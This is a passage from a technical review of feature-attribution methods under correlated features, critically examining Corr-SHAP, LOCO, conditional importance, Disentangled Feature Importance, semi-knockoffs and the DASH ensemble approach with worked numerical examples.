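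They say sampling in this way is often infeasible, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko's random orderings already do it. The penalty could still help if it favoured coalitions whose marginal contributions are furthest from the average, but there is no general reason to expect this of uncorrelated coalitions.

### The effect of conditional means

Any lasting shift of credit in Corr-SHAP must come from how it fills in missing features. When f = x₂, the method sets income to its conditional mean of 0.8 if only schooling is known. It therefore reproduces the conditional Shapley values, 0.4 for schooling and 0.6 for income, at every λ.

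The match is exact for linear models. In other models, the output for an average record can differ from the average output over all the possible records. Suppose the lender's model returns 1 (approval) for incomes above 0.5 and 0 (rejection) otherwise. About 69% of people with schooling of 1 have an income above 0.5, so the model's average output for them is about 0.69. Corr-SHAP instead runs the model once, with their average income of 0.8, and gets 1.

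| Known features | True conditional v(S) | v(S) with conditional means |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.31 | 0 |
| schooling only | 0.69 | 1 |
| income only | 1 | 1 |
| schooling and income | 1 | 1 |

For the applicant who scores 1 on both features, the true conditional Shapley values are 0.19 for schooling and 0.50 for income. With conditional means, both features get 0.50, and drawing more coalitions would not reduce this error. El Hamdi and colleagues also offer an alternative that draws the missing features from their conditional distribution, which avoids the problem if the data are Gaussian. They recommend the conditional mean as the default because it varies less. Their experiments all used boosted decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, like this lender's.

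### What the Corr-SHAP experiments found

El Hamdi and colleagues tested the method on two medical datasets and two synthetic ones. They compared it with Tree or Kernel SHAP, permutation importance and Leverage SHAP, a more recent way of sampling coalitions. The numerical results are median ratios between the attributions from different methods.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Corr-SHAP / Kernel SHAP | Corr-SHAP / Leverage SHAP |
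|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| heart disease | 303 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| synthetic, correlations about 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| synthetic, correlations 0.85–0.90 | 2,000 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A median ratio of 1 shows that two methods gave attributions of similar size overall, but they can still rank the features differently. The low ratios in the last column also don't show that Corr-SHAP is better. Leverage SHAP and Kernel SHAP are both meant to estimate Shapley values, so with the same value function they should approach the same answers. If Corr-SHAP's attributions are similar in size to one method's and about half the size of the other's, a likely explanation is that the comparison used different settings or too few samples.

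On the Pima data, all the methods ranked glucose, age and body mass index highest. Corr-SHAP gave less credit to glucose than Kernel SHAP did, and more to insulin, which has a correlation of 0.33 with glucose. Conditional means would be expected to shift credit this way, which is the opposite of down-weighting redundant features. El Hamdi and colleagues call the result more clinically plausible, but they have no independent measure of how much each feature should count.

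The first synthetic dataset has a known answer because the outcome depends only on the sign of x₁, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ form a chain of near-copies. Corr-SHAP divided the credit among all four features. Leverage SHAP gave nearly all of it to x₁, and the other methods concentrated it on x₁ or x₂. El Hamdi and colleagues call this concentration "feature collapse" and conclude that only Corr-SHAP reflects how the data arose. But since only x₁ determines the outcome, an attribution that gives it all the credit is correct about the data. It is also correct about the model if the trees split only on x₁. Sharing the credit instead shows which features carry information about the outcome.

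In the second synthetic dataset, the outcome is the sign of the sum of five correlated features. These features contribute equally by design, so Corr-SHAP's more even division of credit is closer to the truth there.

The paper's central claim is that Corr-SHAP has lower variance and gives more stable rankings. Testing this would require running each method repeatedly on the same model, with the same number of model evaluations, and comparing how much the attributions change. The paper doesn't report these variances, effective sample sizes or running times. Its violin plots show how attributions vary across patients and features, not across repeated runs. In the second synthetic dataset, Corr-SHAP had the widest spread of all the methods.

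## Disentangled and conditional feature importance

Another way to rank features is to remove them one at a time and measure how much accuracy the model loses. These scores are global, because they measure accuracy over a whole dataset, and they don't use the Shapley formula. When features are correlated, the scores depend heavily on how the analyst removes a feature.

### Three ways to remove a feature

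Permutation importance shuffles one column of the test data without retraining the model, so each applicant has, for example, someone else's income but their own schooling. The score is the resulting rise in the model's average squared error. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, deletes the column, trains a new model without it, and compares the two models' errors.

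Conditional feature importance keeps the trained model but replaces a feature with a random draw from its distribution given the other features. If the feature is income, an applicant with a lot of schooling therefore gets an income typical of well-educated people.

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both features are Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and the model has learned the correct formula. The scores for X₁ are then as follows.

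- Permutation replaces X₁ with an unrelated value. The average squared difference between two unrelated values is 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the correlation.
- After LOCO deletes X₁, the best model is (1 + ρ)X₂. It misses only the part of X₁ that X₂ cannot predict, which has variance 1 − ρ².
- The conditional draw differs from the real X₁ only in that unpredictable part. The average squared difference is 2(1 − ρ²), twice the LOCO score.

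| Correlation | Permutation | LOCO | Conditional | Deleting both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.98 |

### Why near-duplicates can both look worthless

At a correlation of 0.99, LOCO gives each feature a score of 0.02, although deleting both would raise the loss by 3.98. Refitting without X₁ raises the weight on X₂ from 1 to 1.99, which recovers almost all the lost accuracy. The scores are correct, since removing either feature alone does little harm, but an analyst who deleted every low-scoring feature at once would lose the whole signal. The analyst can avoid this by scoring the pair as a group, or by deleting one feature at a time and recalculating, because the score of X₂ rises to 3.96 once X₁ is gone.

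Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive formulas for any number of equally collinear features. They build each feature from its own independent variable plus Δ times each of the others, so Δ sets the collinearity. On a square-root scale, the scores for a feature with coefficient β are

permutation = β √(2 Var(X)) and LOCO = β (1 − Δ) √(1 + c),

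where c is the fraction of β that each remaining feature takes over when the model is refitted. With two features, each has a variance of 1 + Δ². Setting β to 1, squaring the scores and dividing them by this variance gives the permutation and LOCO results above. The formula for c is a conjecture in the paper, supported by simulations, but ordinary regression theory proves it: c is each remaining feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts the deleted one.

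Bladen and colleagues also show that LOCO is proportional to a coefficient's t-statistic, the usual measure of its statistical significance. LOCO therefore falls under collinearity for the same reason that a collinear feature's coefficient can be large but not significant. Their formulas matched simulated linear regressions almost exactly. Random forests followed the same trends less closely, with LOCO scores below the formula's values when collinearity was weak and above them when it was strong.

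The derivation assumes that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones. Bladen and colleagues expect errors in the coefficients to have little effect, but the effect can be large when inputs are near-duplicates. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, 100 records and a noise variance of 1, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.71. A model with coefficients of 0.29 and 1.71 predicts almost as well as the correct one, but its permutation scores are about 0.17 and 5.8 instead of 2 each. Another sample could reverse the two scores. Averaging importance over several models is one response to this instability.

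### Shuffling and unrealistic records

Like marginal Shapley values, permutation importance relies on records that could not occur, because it shuffles one column independently of the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a linear regression with interaction terms, fitted to 506 records of Boston house values. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84.

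They then restricted the shuffling to the part of each feature that the other features don't predict. Their method uses ranks to convert each feature to a Gaussian distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors, and converts the result back. This reproduces the features' joint distribution exactly if the converted features are jointly Gaussian. With this method, the zoning score fell from 220 to 0.72.

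SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a house worth $8,800, it attributed $448,000 to the local property-tax rate, because the calculation included predictions as low as minus $1 million. A random forest was much less affected, since it cannot predict values outside the range of its training data.

Removing unrealistic records explains only part of the fall from 220 to 0.72. Restricting the shuffle also turns permutation importance into conditional importance, which shrinks under collinearity even when the model behaves well everywhere. In a simulated linear example from the same paper, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 cut their true conditional scores from 0.167 to 0.033, with no extrapolation involved.

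### One quantity under several names

LOCO and conditional importance look like different methods, and some guides warn against comparing them. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that researchers should first define the quantity they want and only then choose how to estimate it. With squared error and the best possible model, LOCO and half the conditional score are both equal to the total Sobol' index, a measure from engineering of how much the prediction still varies once all the other features are known. (One of their seven formulas for this index uses the variance of Y itself, which wrongly adds the noise. It should use the variance of the prediction.)

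The choice between the two methods therefore depends on computation. LOCO needs a new model of the outcome for every feature, while the conditional method needs a model of each feature given the others. LOCO's scores also varied more from run to run in the experiments.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also propose a minimal axiom that a feature's score should be zero if and only if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. LOCO and conditional importance satisfy it. Permutation importance does too, which is more surprising because shuffling ignores correlations. However, the best model doesn't use a feature that adds no information, so shuffling that feature doesn't worsen its predictions. Conditional Shapley values violate the axiom because they give credit to proxies.

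They tested this with 5,000 simulated records and ten correlated features. Every score that satisfies the axiom assigned approximately zero to an irrelevant feature, but the conditional Shapley score did not. On the Washington bike-rental data, the same scores assigned approximately zero to the year, which is surprising because the scheme was growing. The researchers acknowledge that the year might matter, so they also added an artificial irrelevant feature and got the same result.

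The result for permutation importance requires the trained model to ignore irrelevant features. A Lasso that keeps a proxy and drops the real cause would give the proxy a high permutation score. The axiom also fails for exact duplicates, since both would have to score zero. The researchers therefore assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Some users want both near-duplicates to score highly because both carry the signal. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) designed a score for these users, DFI, which is calculated in three steps.

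1. Convert the features X into the same number of independent variables Z, which the paper calls latent features. The method uses optimal transport, which finds the conversion that moves the data the least, measured by squared distance.
2. Score each latent variable by how much the expected outcome varies when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. This is the LOCO score, and no correlation remains to shrink it.
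3. Pass the scores back to the original features, according to how strongly each feature responds to each latent variable.

The score of feature l is

DFIₗ = Σⱼ E[ Var( η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ ) × (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)² ],

where η(Z) is the expected outcome given the latent variables, Z₋ⱼ is all of them except Zⱼ, and Sₗ is the expected value of feature l given Z.

If the features are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the conversion is Z = Σ^(−1/2) X, where Σ is their correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, this means that

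- X₁ = 0.894 Z₁ + 0.447 Z₂
- X₂ = 0.447 Z₁ + 0.894 Z₂.

The squared weights are 0.8 and 0.2. In the example where Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, each latent variable has a weight of 1.342, so its score is 1.342² = 1.8. Each original feature then gets 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.8. In general, each feature's score is 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.99, each feature gets 1.99, compared with 0.02 under LOCO.

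The two scores add up to the variance that the features explain, which is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.8. DFI scores add up this way in every linear model with standardized Gaussian features, where they match the division of explained variance that Abraham Genizi published in 1993. With only two features, they also match the Shapley division of explained variance under the conditional value function. When the outcome involves interactions between latent variables, the scores add up to more than the explained variance, because DFI counts each interaction once for every variable in it.

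DFI also shares the main drawback of conditional Shapley values, which is that it can credit a feature that adds nothing once the other features are known. In the lending example, suppose that repayment equals income plus noise. The latent scores are then 0.2 and 0.8, so schooling scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and income scores 0.68, even though schooling adds nothing once income is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore object that DFI inflates the importance of irrelevant features and can lead to many false discoveries. Du and colleagues reply that they did not design DFI for choosing features. A high score means that a feature reflects the predictive signal, but the feature may still be dispensable.

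### What the transport map assumes

Many conversions produce independent variables, and they lead to different scores. One alternative, which Du and colleagues cover in an appendix, takes the features in a fixed order. The first latent variable is the first feature, and each later one is the part of the next feature that the earlier ones do not predict. For the lending example with repayment equal to income plus noise, the results are:

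| Conversion | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|
| least movement (the default) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| in order, schooling first | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| in order, income first | 0.64 | 1 |

The middle row ranks schooling first even though repayment depends only on income. All three conversions fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which one to use. The default at least treats the features alike, but it is only a convention that the best latent variables are those closest to the standardized features. They may not correspond to real underlying factors, such as family background.

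The choice of conversion matters even in the paper's example of two identical features, where the shared value becomes one latent variable and an unrelated random number becomes the other. If both coefficients are 1 and the features have a variance of 1, each feature scores 4, the entire explained variance. Under the default conversion, each feature's score approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1.

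Du and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe DFI as a family of estimands. In practice, they also add a small amount of randomness to the conversion so that the solution is unique even when a feature has only a few possible values. They advise users to report the amount of randomness added and to check whether the ranking depends on it.

### Guarantees and experiments for DFI

The main statistical result is that DFI estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true score in large samples, which allows confidence intervals. This result requires fairly accurate estimates of the outcome model, the conversion and the conversion's slopes, with the number of features fixed as the sample grows. The normal approximation fails when the true score is zero, so the researchers widen the intervals.

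They tested the intervals only in that excluded case, where every feature is irrelevant and has a true score of zero. In simulations with 100 to 750 records, intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time did so 91–99% of the time at the default setting. These results provide little evidence about the intervals for important features.

The other simulations used 2,000 records, 100 repetitions and random forests. In one, Y = 5X₁ + noise, and X₂ was absent from the equation but had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The exact scores for X₁ and X₂ are 9 and 0 under LOCO, and 17 and 8 under DFI. Du and colleagues consider DFI's score for X₂ an advantage, because X₂ is informative about Y when X₁ is unknown.

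That defence doesn't work for another of their simulations, where Y = 5X₁ + noise and X₂ = 3X₁² + noise. X₂ doesn't help predict the average of Y, alone or alongside X₁, because a large X₂ is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative X₁. DFI and the estimated Shapley values still gave X₂ credit, though its exact Shapley value is zero.

In a third simulation, Y = 5cos(X₁) + 5cos(X₂) + noise, and Du and colleagues report that only DFI's total stayed close to the explained variance. They describe this model as additive in the latent variables, but correlation between the features makes each cosine depend on both latent variables, so the model is no longer additive in them. At a correlation of 0.8, the explained variance is 16.2 and the exact DFI scores add up to about 22.8, so a total near 16 would underestimate the exact DFI total.

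The real data covered 611 HIV samples, each with 832 features describing the virus's outer protein. The outcome was whether the virus resisted an antibody called VRC01. DFI flagged 30 features as significant. The three highest-scoring groups were the sites where the antibody binds, sites that vary together with those, and sites that affect the nearby sugar coating. An earlier analysis with a different score also identified binding and sugar-related sites. The result is biologically plausible, but the data have more features than samples, so they don't meet the conditions of the theorem.

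### Semi-knockoffs

A LOCO score of 0.02 might reflect a real contribution or sampling noise. Ordinary t-tests cannot tell which, for the same reason that DFI's intervals fail at zero. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) offers a test, usable with any trained model, of whether a feature carries information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. For a continuous feature, the test works as follows.

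1. In each record, replace the feature with a prediction from the other features, plus a prediction error borrowed from a random record.
2. Make a second altered copy of the record in the same way, but use the outcome as well as the other features to make the prediction.
3. Run the trained model on both copies and compare its errors.
4. Apply a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon test, to the errors from all the records.

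If the feature adds nothing, knowing the outcome does not improve the prediction in step 2, and the two copies are equally likely to have the larger error. If the feature adds something, the second copy tends to be closer to the original and have the smaller error.

Earlier tests compared an altered record with the original. They required separate test data because a model fits its training records too well. Semi-knockoffs compare two altered copies instead, so the analyst can use all the data for both training and testing. In simulations with 300 records and 50 features, the method found more of the relevant features than a similar test that set data aside.

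The guarantee covers both the chance of flagging a given irrelevant feature and the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among all those flagged. It holds for any model and any sample size, but only if the analyst knows the true averages that steps 1 and 2 try to predict. In practice the analyst has to estimate them. For that case, the researchers prove that, under further conditions, the two copies' error distributions converge as the sample grows, and they conjecture that control of false positives carries over. Their experiments, including one on breast-cancer data with an artificial irrelevant feature, support the conjecture.

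The guarantee does not cover missed features. In a small sample, the test could easily miss both of two near-duplicates with LOCO scores of 0.02, even though the pair is essential. The test also has no power if the outcome depends only on the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero and independent of the others. The outcome then indicates the feature's size but not its sign, so it doesn't improve the prediction in step 2.

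### Matching the score to the question

Reyero Lobo and colleagues use house prices to show why no single importance score suits everyone. The number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, so someone interested in unique contributions would want to discount both, while someone looking for useful predictors would not, since either one predicts the price well.

The scores can differ completely when the model is used even though a better one is available. Suppose repayment equals income plus noise, and the lender records both features but uses the model f = 0.8x₁, which depends only on schooling.

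| Question | Score | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model use the feature? | permutation | 1.28 | 0 |
| Does the feature add information beyond the rest? | LOCO | 0 | 0.36 |
| How much of the shared signal does it carry? | DFI | 0.32 | 0.68 |

LOCO and DFI describe the best model of repayment here, so they would be the same for any lender with these data. Only permutation importance shows that this lender's decisions depend on schooling, which is what an auditor needs to know. The lender could learn from LOCO that it would predict better by using income and could then stop collecting data on schooling. DFI would suit a researcher who wants to know which recorded features reflect a borrower's ability to repay.

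Conditional importance is zero for both income and schooling in this model. The model ignores income, and replacing schooling with a value drawn based on income leaves the model's average error unchanged. The score equals twice LOCO only for the best possible model, so with a weaker model, a feature can score zero even when the model uses it or the feature is informative.

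## DASH and the limit on stable feature rankings

Retraining a model can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features without making its predictions worse. One widely used breast-cancer dataset has 30 features, including the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei in a sample, which have a correlation of 0.98. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models on these data, each with a different random seed and data split, and ranked the features by SHAP. The flip rate, which measures how often two features change places between models, was 48% for perimeter and area, close to the 50% that random ordering would give.

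Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the way boosting works. A boosted model adds trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the remaining errors. If an early tree splits on perimeter, later trees tend to keep using it, so perimeter gets more importance than area. In simulations with groups of five equally important features, importance became more concentrated on one feature as a single model grew, but not when the researchers averaged many independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

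### The theorem and its proof

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete. Their definitions are all-or-nothing:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (Completeness in integrated gradients is a different property.)

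The proof assumes that the class of models has the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains models that rank them in opposite orders. The property matters in practice when those models predict equally well.

Suppose model A gives perimeter a larger attribution than area, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both.

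Under these definitions, the proof doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to A requires perimeter above area, and faithfulness to B requires the reverse. A tie is faithful to neither, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. The three-way conflict appears if "faithful" means only that the ranking never contradicts a model's order, which allows ties. Caraker and colleagues use a measure of this weaker kind when they assess ties. With this weaker meaning, a ranking can have any two of the properties. A single model's ranking is faithful and complete, an alphabetical list is stable and complete, and a ranking that ties perimeter with area is stable and faithful.

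### When do good models disagree?

One fixed ranking can't match two models that rank features differently, so it matters when the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, it is equally likely to produce either order.

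Real features are seldom interchangeable, and correlation makes their ranking unstable only when they are also similarly important. In the breast-cancer data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%. In records from LendingClub, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86 but never changed places, because age contributed about three times as much. Two independent features with equal effects could also change places because of sampling noise. Collinearity makes such changes more common because it makes separate effects harder to estimate.

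Something must also make the models differ. XGBoost, the boosting software in most of these experiments, produces the same model for every seed unless it samples rows or columns. Caraker and colleagues describe sampling 80% of the rows as the default, but XGBoost uses all rows by default. Their example code changes only the seed, so it would train the same model 25 times. The underlying problem remains without XGBoost's sampling, though. When they turned off XGBoost's sampling and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs of features had flip rates above 10%, compared with 67 when XGBoost did the sampling.

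### What Lean checked

The impossibility theorem is one of 305 results that Caraker and colleagues checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Only 80 of the results have proofs of five lines or more. The theorem's only hypothesis is the Rashomon property. Other results depend on some or all of 16 axioms, a few of which are technical declarations.

The two most important modelling axioms are that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that those counts follow a given formula. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms describe XGBoost. In the breast-cancer models, the ratio of attribution to split count was far from constant, with a standard deviation of 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees six levels deep.

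Checking the proofs in Lean was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. The check does not cover the survey or the other experiments, and the result for random forests has only an informal argument.

### How uneven the attributions become

For boosted trees, the axioms imply that the feature used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of any other feature in its group, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 10.3 at 0.95. The ratios of split counts in trained models were much smaller at high correlations:

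| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

Caraker and colleagues explain the gap by noting that one split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a Gaussian feature, the best single split captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. They change the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²) and estimate α from the data. For trees with one split, α is 0.60, and the corrected ratio at a correlation of 0.95 is 2.2, close to the observed 2.16. The correction works less well for deeper trees. For trees with six levels, α is again 0.60, and the formula predicts a ratio of 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, but the observed ratio was 1.65.

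The split-count axiom may also misdescribe boosting. It assumes that after a tree uses the first feature, that feature keeps its full signal while the other features lose the part they share with it. But in a linear regression, removing everything one feature explains leaves errors uncorrelated with that feature. Splitting on another feature would then improve the next tree more.

For Lasso, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because, they argue, Lasso keeps one feature from each group and drops the rest. Some fits do this, but others keep more than one feature from a group. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If Lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus 0.18 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, then in a large sample it keeps both features with a coefficient of 0.9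 each, so the ratio is 1.

Random forests train their trees independently, so the arbitrary choices in different trees tend to cancel, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. But a ratio close to 1 doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a very small difference can still change sign. The researchers have not tested the Lasso and random-forest results in experiments, and they give no general formula for neural networks.

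### How DASH works

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) gives up completeness. In its simplest form, the analyst

1. trains M models independently, for example with different seeds and random samples of rows
2. computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model and averages it over the models
3. reports a tie between two features if the gap between their averages is small compared with its uncertainty.

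The test in step 3 divides the average gap by s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the gap across the M models. A result below 1.96 counts as a tie. Above 1.96, the average order is fairly reliable, but individual models may still reverse it. With 25 models and a result of exactly 1.96, about 35% of individual models would reverse the order if the gaps are normally distributed.

The full version trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10–50% of the features. It discards models that predict noticeably worse than the best one, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values.

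In the simulations, these extra steps add little stability beyond simply averaging models with different seeds. Caraker and colleagues measured the average rank correlation between repeated runs on data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups. The full version and simple averaging both scored 0.977, compared with 0.958 for the best single model. A single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, but it also predicted worst, even when the features were uncorrelated, so some of its instability may come from a poor fit. The gains were larger on the breast-cancer data, where the full version scored 0.925, averaging over seeds about 0.86, and the best single model 0.376.

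### How many models are enough?

Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of reversing the true order at 5% or less, DASH needs about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. The 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is 2.71/0.15², or about 120. If Δ/σ is 0.35, 23 models are enough. If the two features are exactly equal, no number of models can settle their order.

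Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating Δ and σ from five pilot models, but this will often fail for close pairs. With five models, the standard error of the gap is 0.45σ, three times the gap between perimeter and area.

They also claim that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%. This figure comes from one synthetic experiment, and the plot's caption describes it as variation in the attributions, not as a flip rate. In another synthetic comparison, 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. On Taiwanese credit-card data, the flip rate for correlated pairs averaged 4%, but one pair stayed at 16%.

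For perimeter and area, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models, then fell to zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact. The researchers had trained only 50 models, so every ensemble of 50 was identical unless they drew the same model more than once. The formula implies about a 14% chance of reversing the true order with 50 models.

### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

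The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because the survey had limited power to detect instability. They give its power as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. They calculate a 32% chance of detecting a pair if its true flip rate is 10%, and a 60% chance if it is 15%.

But the survey can also overstate instability, because a single pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90% if they vary independently. This may explain part of the difference between small and large datasets, and it means 68% isn't a reliable lower bound.

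The survey also counts flips between features that barely affect the predictions, so it doesn't support the statement in the paper's introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets.

Other attribution methods were no more stable. The table shows the share of the 435 feature pairs in the breast-cancer data that had a flip rate above 10% across 50 models.

| Method | Unstable pairs |
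|---|---|
| Tree SHAP | 41% |
| permutation importance | 91% |
| SAGE (approximate) | 92% |
| a method similar to Boruta | 94% |

SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's accuracy among its features, and Boruta compares each feature with shuffled copies. Some of this instability came from the test data, which changed with every seed. With fixed training and test sets, the number of unstable pairs under Tree SHAP fell from 162 to 102 in a similar experiment.

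Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 87% of pairs unstable under Kernel SHAP. Random sampling within Kernel SHAP accounts for little of this, because only 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers explained one network 20 times.

### Can causal knowledge settle the order?

Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP has the same limit if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Swapping the features then changes neither the graph nor the data, so every model has an equally good counterpart with their attributions swapped.

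The theorem concerns only the order of the features, however, and the size of the attributions also matters. Take the earlier example in which Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, the correlation is 0.99, and the fitted coefficients could be 0.29 and 1.71 in either order. For a person who scores 1 on both features, the attributions to X₁ and X₂ are:

| Value function | Coefficients 0.29, 1.71 | Coefficients 1.71, 0.29 |
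|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.29, 1.71 | 1.71, 0.29 |
| conditional | 0.99, 1.01 | 1.01, 0.99 |
| causal, X₁ causes X₂ | 1.14, 0.86 | 1.85, 0.15 |
| causal, X₂ causes X₁ | 0.15, 1.85 | 0.86, 1.14 |

The conditional values hardly change between the two runs, but their order flips. The cause ranks first in both runs under the causal values, even though those values change a lot. Causal knowledge helps here because an arrow between the features breaks the symmetry that the theorem requires, although reversing the arrow would put the other feature first in both runs. If a hidden common cause explains the correlation instead, the causal values equal the marginal ones and the order flips.

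Unequal effects can also stabilize the ranking. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.7, the ranking never flipped once the two coefficients differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference, one experiment gave a flip rate of 48% and another gave zero. Caraker and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The researchers also tested whether the shap software's "interventional" mode avoids the problem. The flip rate stayed near 50% when the effects were equal, and there were no flips when the coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5. But this mode computes marginal values, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not exactly implement causal or conditional SHAP, so the experiment provides little evidence about either method.

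### Average the models or the explanations?

DASH explains each model and averages the explanations. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead recommend averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model (*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, 2026).

The argument is clearest for LOCO, the rise in error after retraining without a feature. If imperfect training adds 0.4 to the error of each model trained without the feature and 0.3 to the error of each model trained with it, each LOCO score is 0.1 too high on average. Averaging ten scores does not remove this bias. Averaging the models' predictions before computing the score reduces it, because the models' individual mistakes partly cancel. If the mistakes are purely random and have a correlation of r between models, averaging B models multiplies the added error by r + (1 − r)/B. For ten models and r = 0.5, this factor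 is 0.55, so the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.055.

The same reasoning applies to SAGE, but it matters much less for permutation and conditional importance. Both compare the same model's error before and after altering a feature, so most of the added error cancels.

Experiments on three synthetic problems matched these predictions. Paillard and colleagues also used ten boosted-tree models to predict body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. The combined model explained 62% of the variation, while the individual models averaged 54%. Its LOCO scores identified two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. When the researchers averaged the ten models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

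Combining the models also made LOCO and SAGE rankings more stable across different parts of the data. However, the features in the three synthetic problems were either independent or had a correlation of only 0.3, so these results provide little evidence about near-duplicates. Two near-duplicates also both have true LOCO scores close to zero, which a better estimate can't change.

Caraker and colleagues reply that explaining one large ensemble does not fix instability. They cite a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, which had a stability of 0.956. But those trees were trained in sequence, whereas Paillard and colleagues propose averaging independently trained models, so the experiment doesn't test that proposal.

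By the additivity axiom, averaging the SHAP values of several models gives exactly the same result as computing SHAP values for the average model, if the background data and output scale are the same. Paillard and colleagues make the same point about integrated gradients. The full version of DASH averages signed SHAP values, so it already explains the average model.

The simpler version takes absolute values before averaging, which can change the result. Suppose one model is 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and another is −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. Their average is x₁ + x₂, which gives each feature a SHAP value of 1 for a person who scores 1 on both. Averaging the absolute values instead gives each feature 1.5, because the opposite signs no longer cancel.

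### When someone has to name one reason

Caraker and colleagues apply DASH to credit decisions. They explain that American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, one training run may lead the lender to cite low income and another to cite too much debt. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the top reason for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

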